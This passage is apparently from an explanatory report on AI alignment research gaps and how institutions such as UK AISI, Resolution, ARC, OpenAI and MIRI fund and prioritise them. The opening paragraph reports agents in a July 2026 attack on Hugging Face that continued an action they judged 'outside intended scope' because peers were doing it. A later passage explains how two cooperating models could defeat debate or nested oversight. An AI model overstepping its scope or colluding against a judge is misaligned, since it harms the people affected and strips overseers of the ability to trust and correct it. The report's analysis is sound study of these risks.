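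Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none shows the agents were fully aligned to begin with. They are good evidence that current safety training doesn't guarantee good group behaviour, but weaker evidence about groups of properly aligned agents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a group can make matters worse. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope" but its peers were doing it, so they should continue.

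Großmann argues that if developers try to align the whole group instead, the same problem returns when the group deals with people, institutions and other groups. If the ten cities agreed to share their water fairly, their agents might still ruin the farms that use the same source. Harm can also build up through feedback. If a system sends police wherever they have recorded the most crime, they will record more crime there and the system will then send even more police, even if every record is accurate.

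Safety doesn't carry over automatically, but theorists can look for rules under which it would. If each city had to pay the full £3,000 for every extra million litres, its agent would stop pumping. Economists know a lot about designing such rules, but the designers have to know what harm to charge for, and superhuman agents may affect one another in ways no one has thought of.

This gap also affects oversight, because debate relies on models opposing each other, and nested oversight relies on each model reporting honestly on the next. Two models that cooperated against the judge could defeat either method.

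### Where the institutions put their effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has spread its funding across many research areas without ranking them. *Our priority research areas* describes the two aims of its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, which are to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. AISI warns readers not to treat the amount of detail on each area as a ranking. It funds such a wide range because it expects progress to need many disciplines, from mathematics to cognitive science.

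In February 2026, the UK government announced that the Alignment Project would give £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The UK AI Security Institute had received more than 800 applications. One grant went to Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, for its work on Scientist AI. The government promised a second round for the summer, but the institute later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow (*The Alignment Project*).

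Some of the institute's researchers have since taken a narrower approach, founding the non-profit Resolution with colleagues from the research group Timaeus. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. They want to combine theory with automated research, because theory can help people decide which of the AI systems' ideas are worth pursuing. In their view, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". This partly answers the worry about unscorable research in the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which Irving co-wrote. But a proof helps only if its assumptions hold for real systems, which people still have to judge.

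According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is nearly five times the Alignment Project's first round. The head of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, called the Resolution grant the organisation's biggest for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

ARC concentrates on explaining the internals of AI models. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and wants a backup ready for that case. He expects people would then have only months or years to find another approach, while dealing with one emergency after another. He thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a good chance of finding this out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually quick for such ambitious theory.

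AI developers put much of their effort into methods they can test on their own models, as in Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project partly because those methods might fail. If they do, OpenAI says, it will be especially important that outside researchers have done "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company thinks developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the highest-ranked gaps partly to groups with much less computing power.

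MIRI, whose researchers did much of the work on agents that modify themselves, now puts stopping AI development ahead of any research programme. Großmann quotes its 2026 statement that extinction from AI is "a live possibility" and that the only reasonable response is to stop until alignment is solved. He objects that this treats alignment as a problem people can solve once and for all, when they will have to keep working on it as AI systems and society change. But the case for stopping holds even without a permanent solution, as long as continuing now is more dangerous than waiting.

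A halt would give people more time to work on the gaps, though it would not close any of them. Much of the most pressing work could continue, because researchers can study generalisation and oversight with existing models. Christiano doubts that people could delay uncontrollable AI for as long as four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger, which is one reason he wants to develop the theory in advance.
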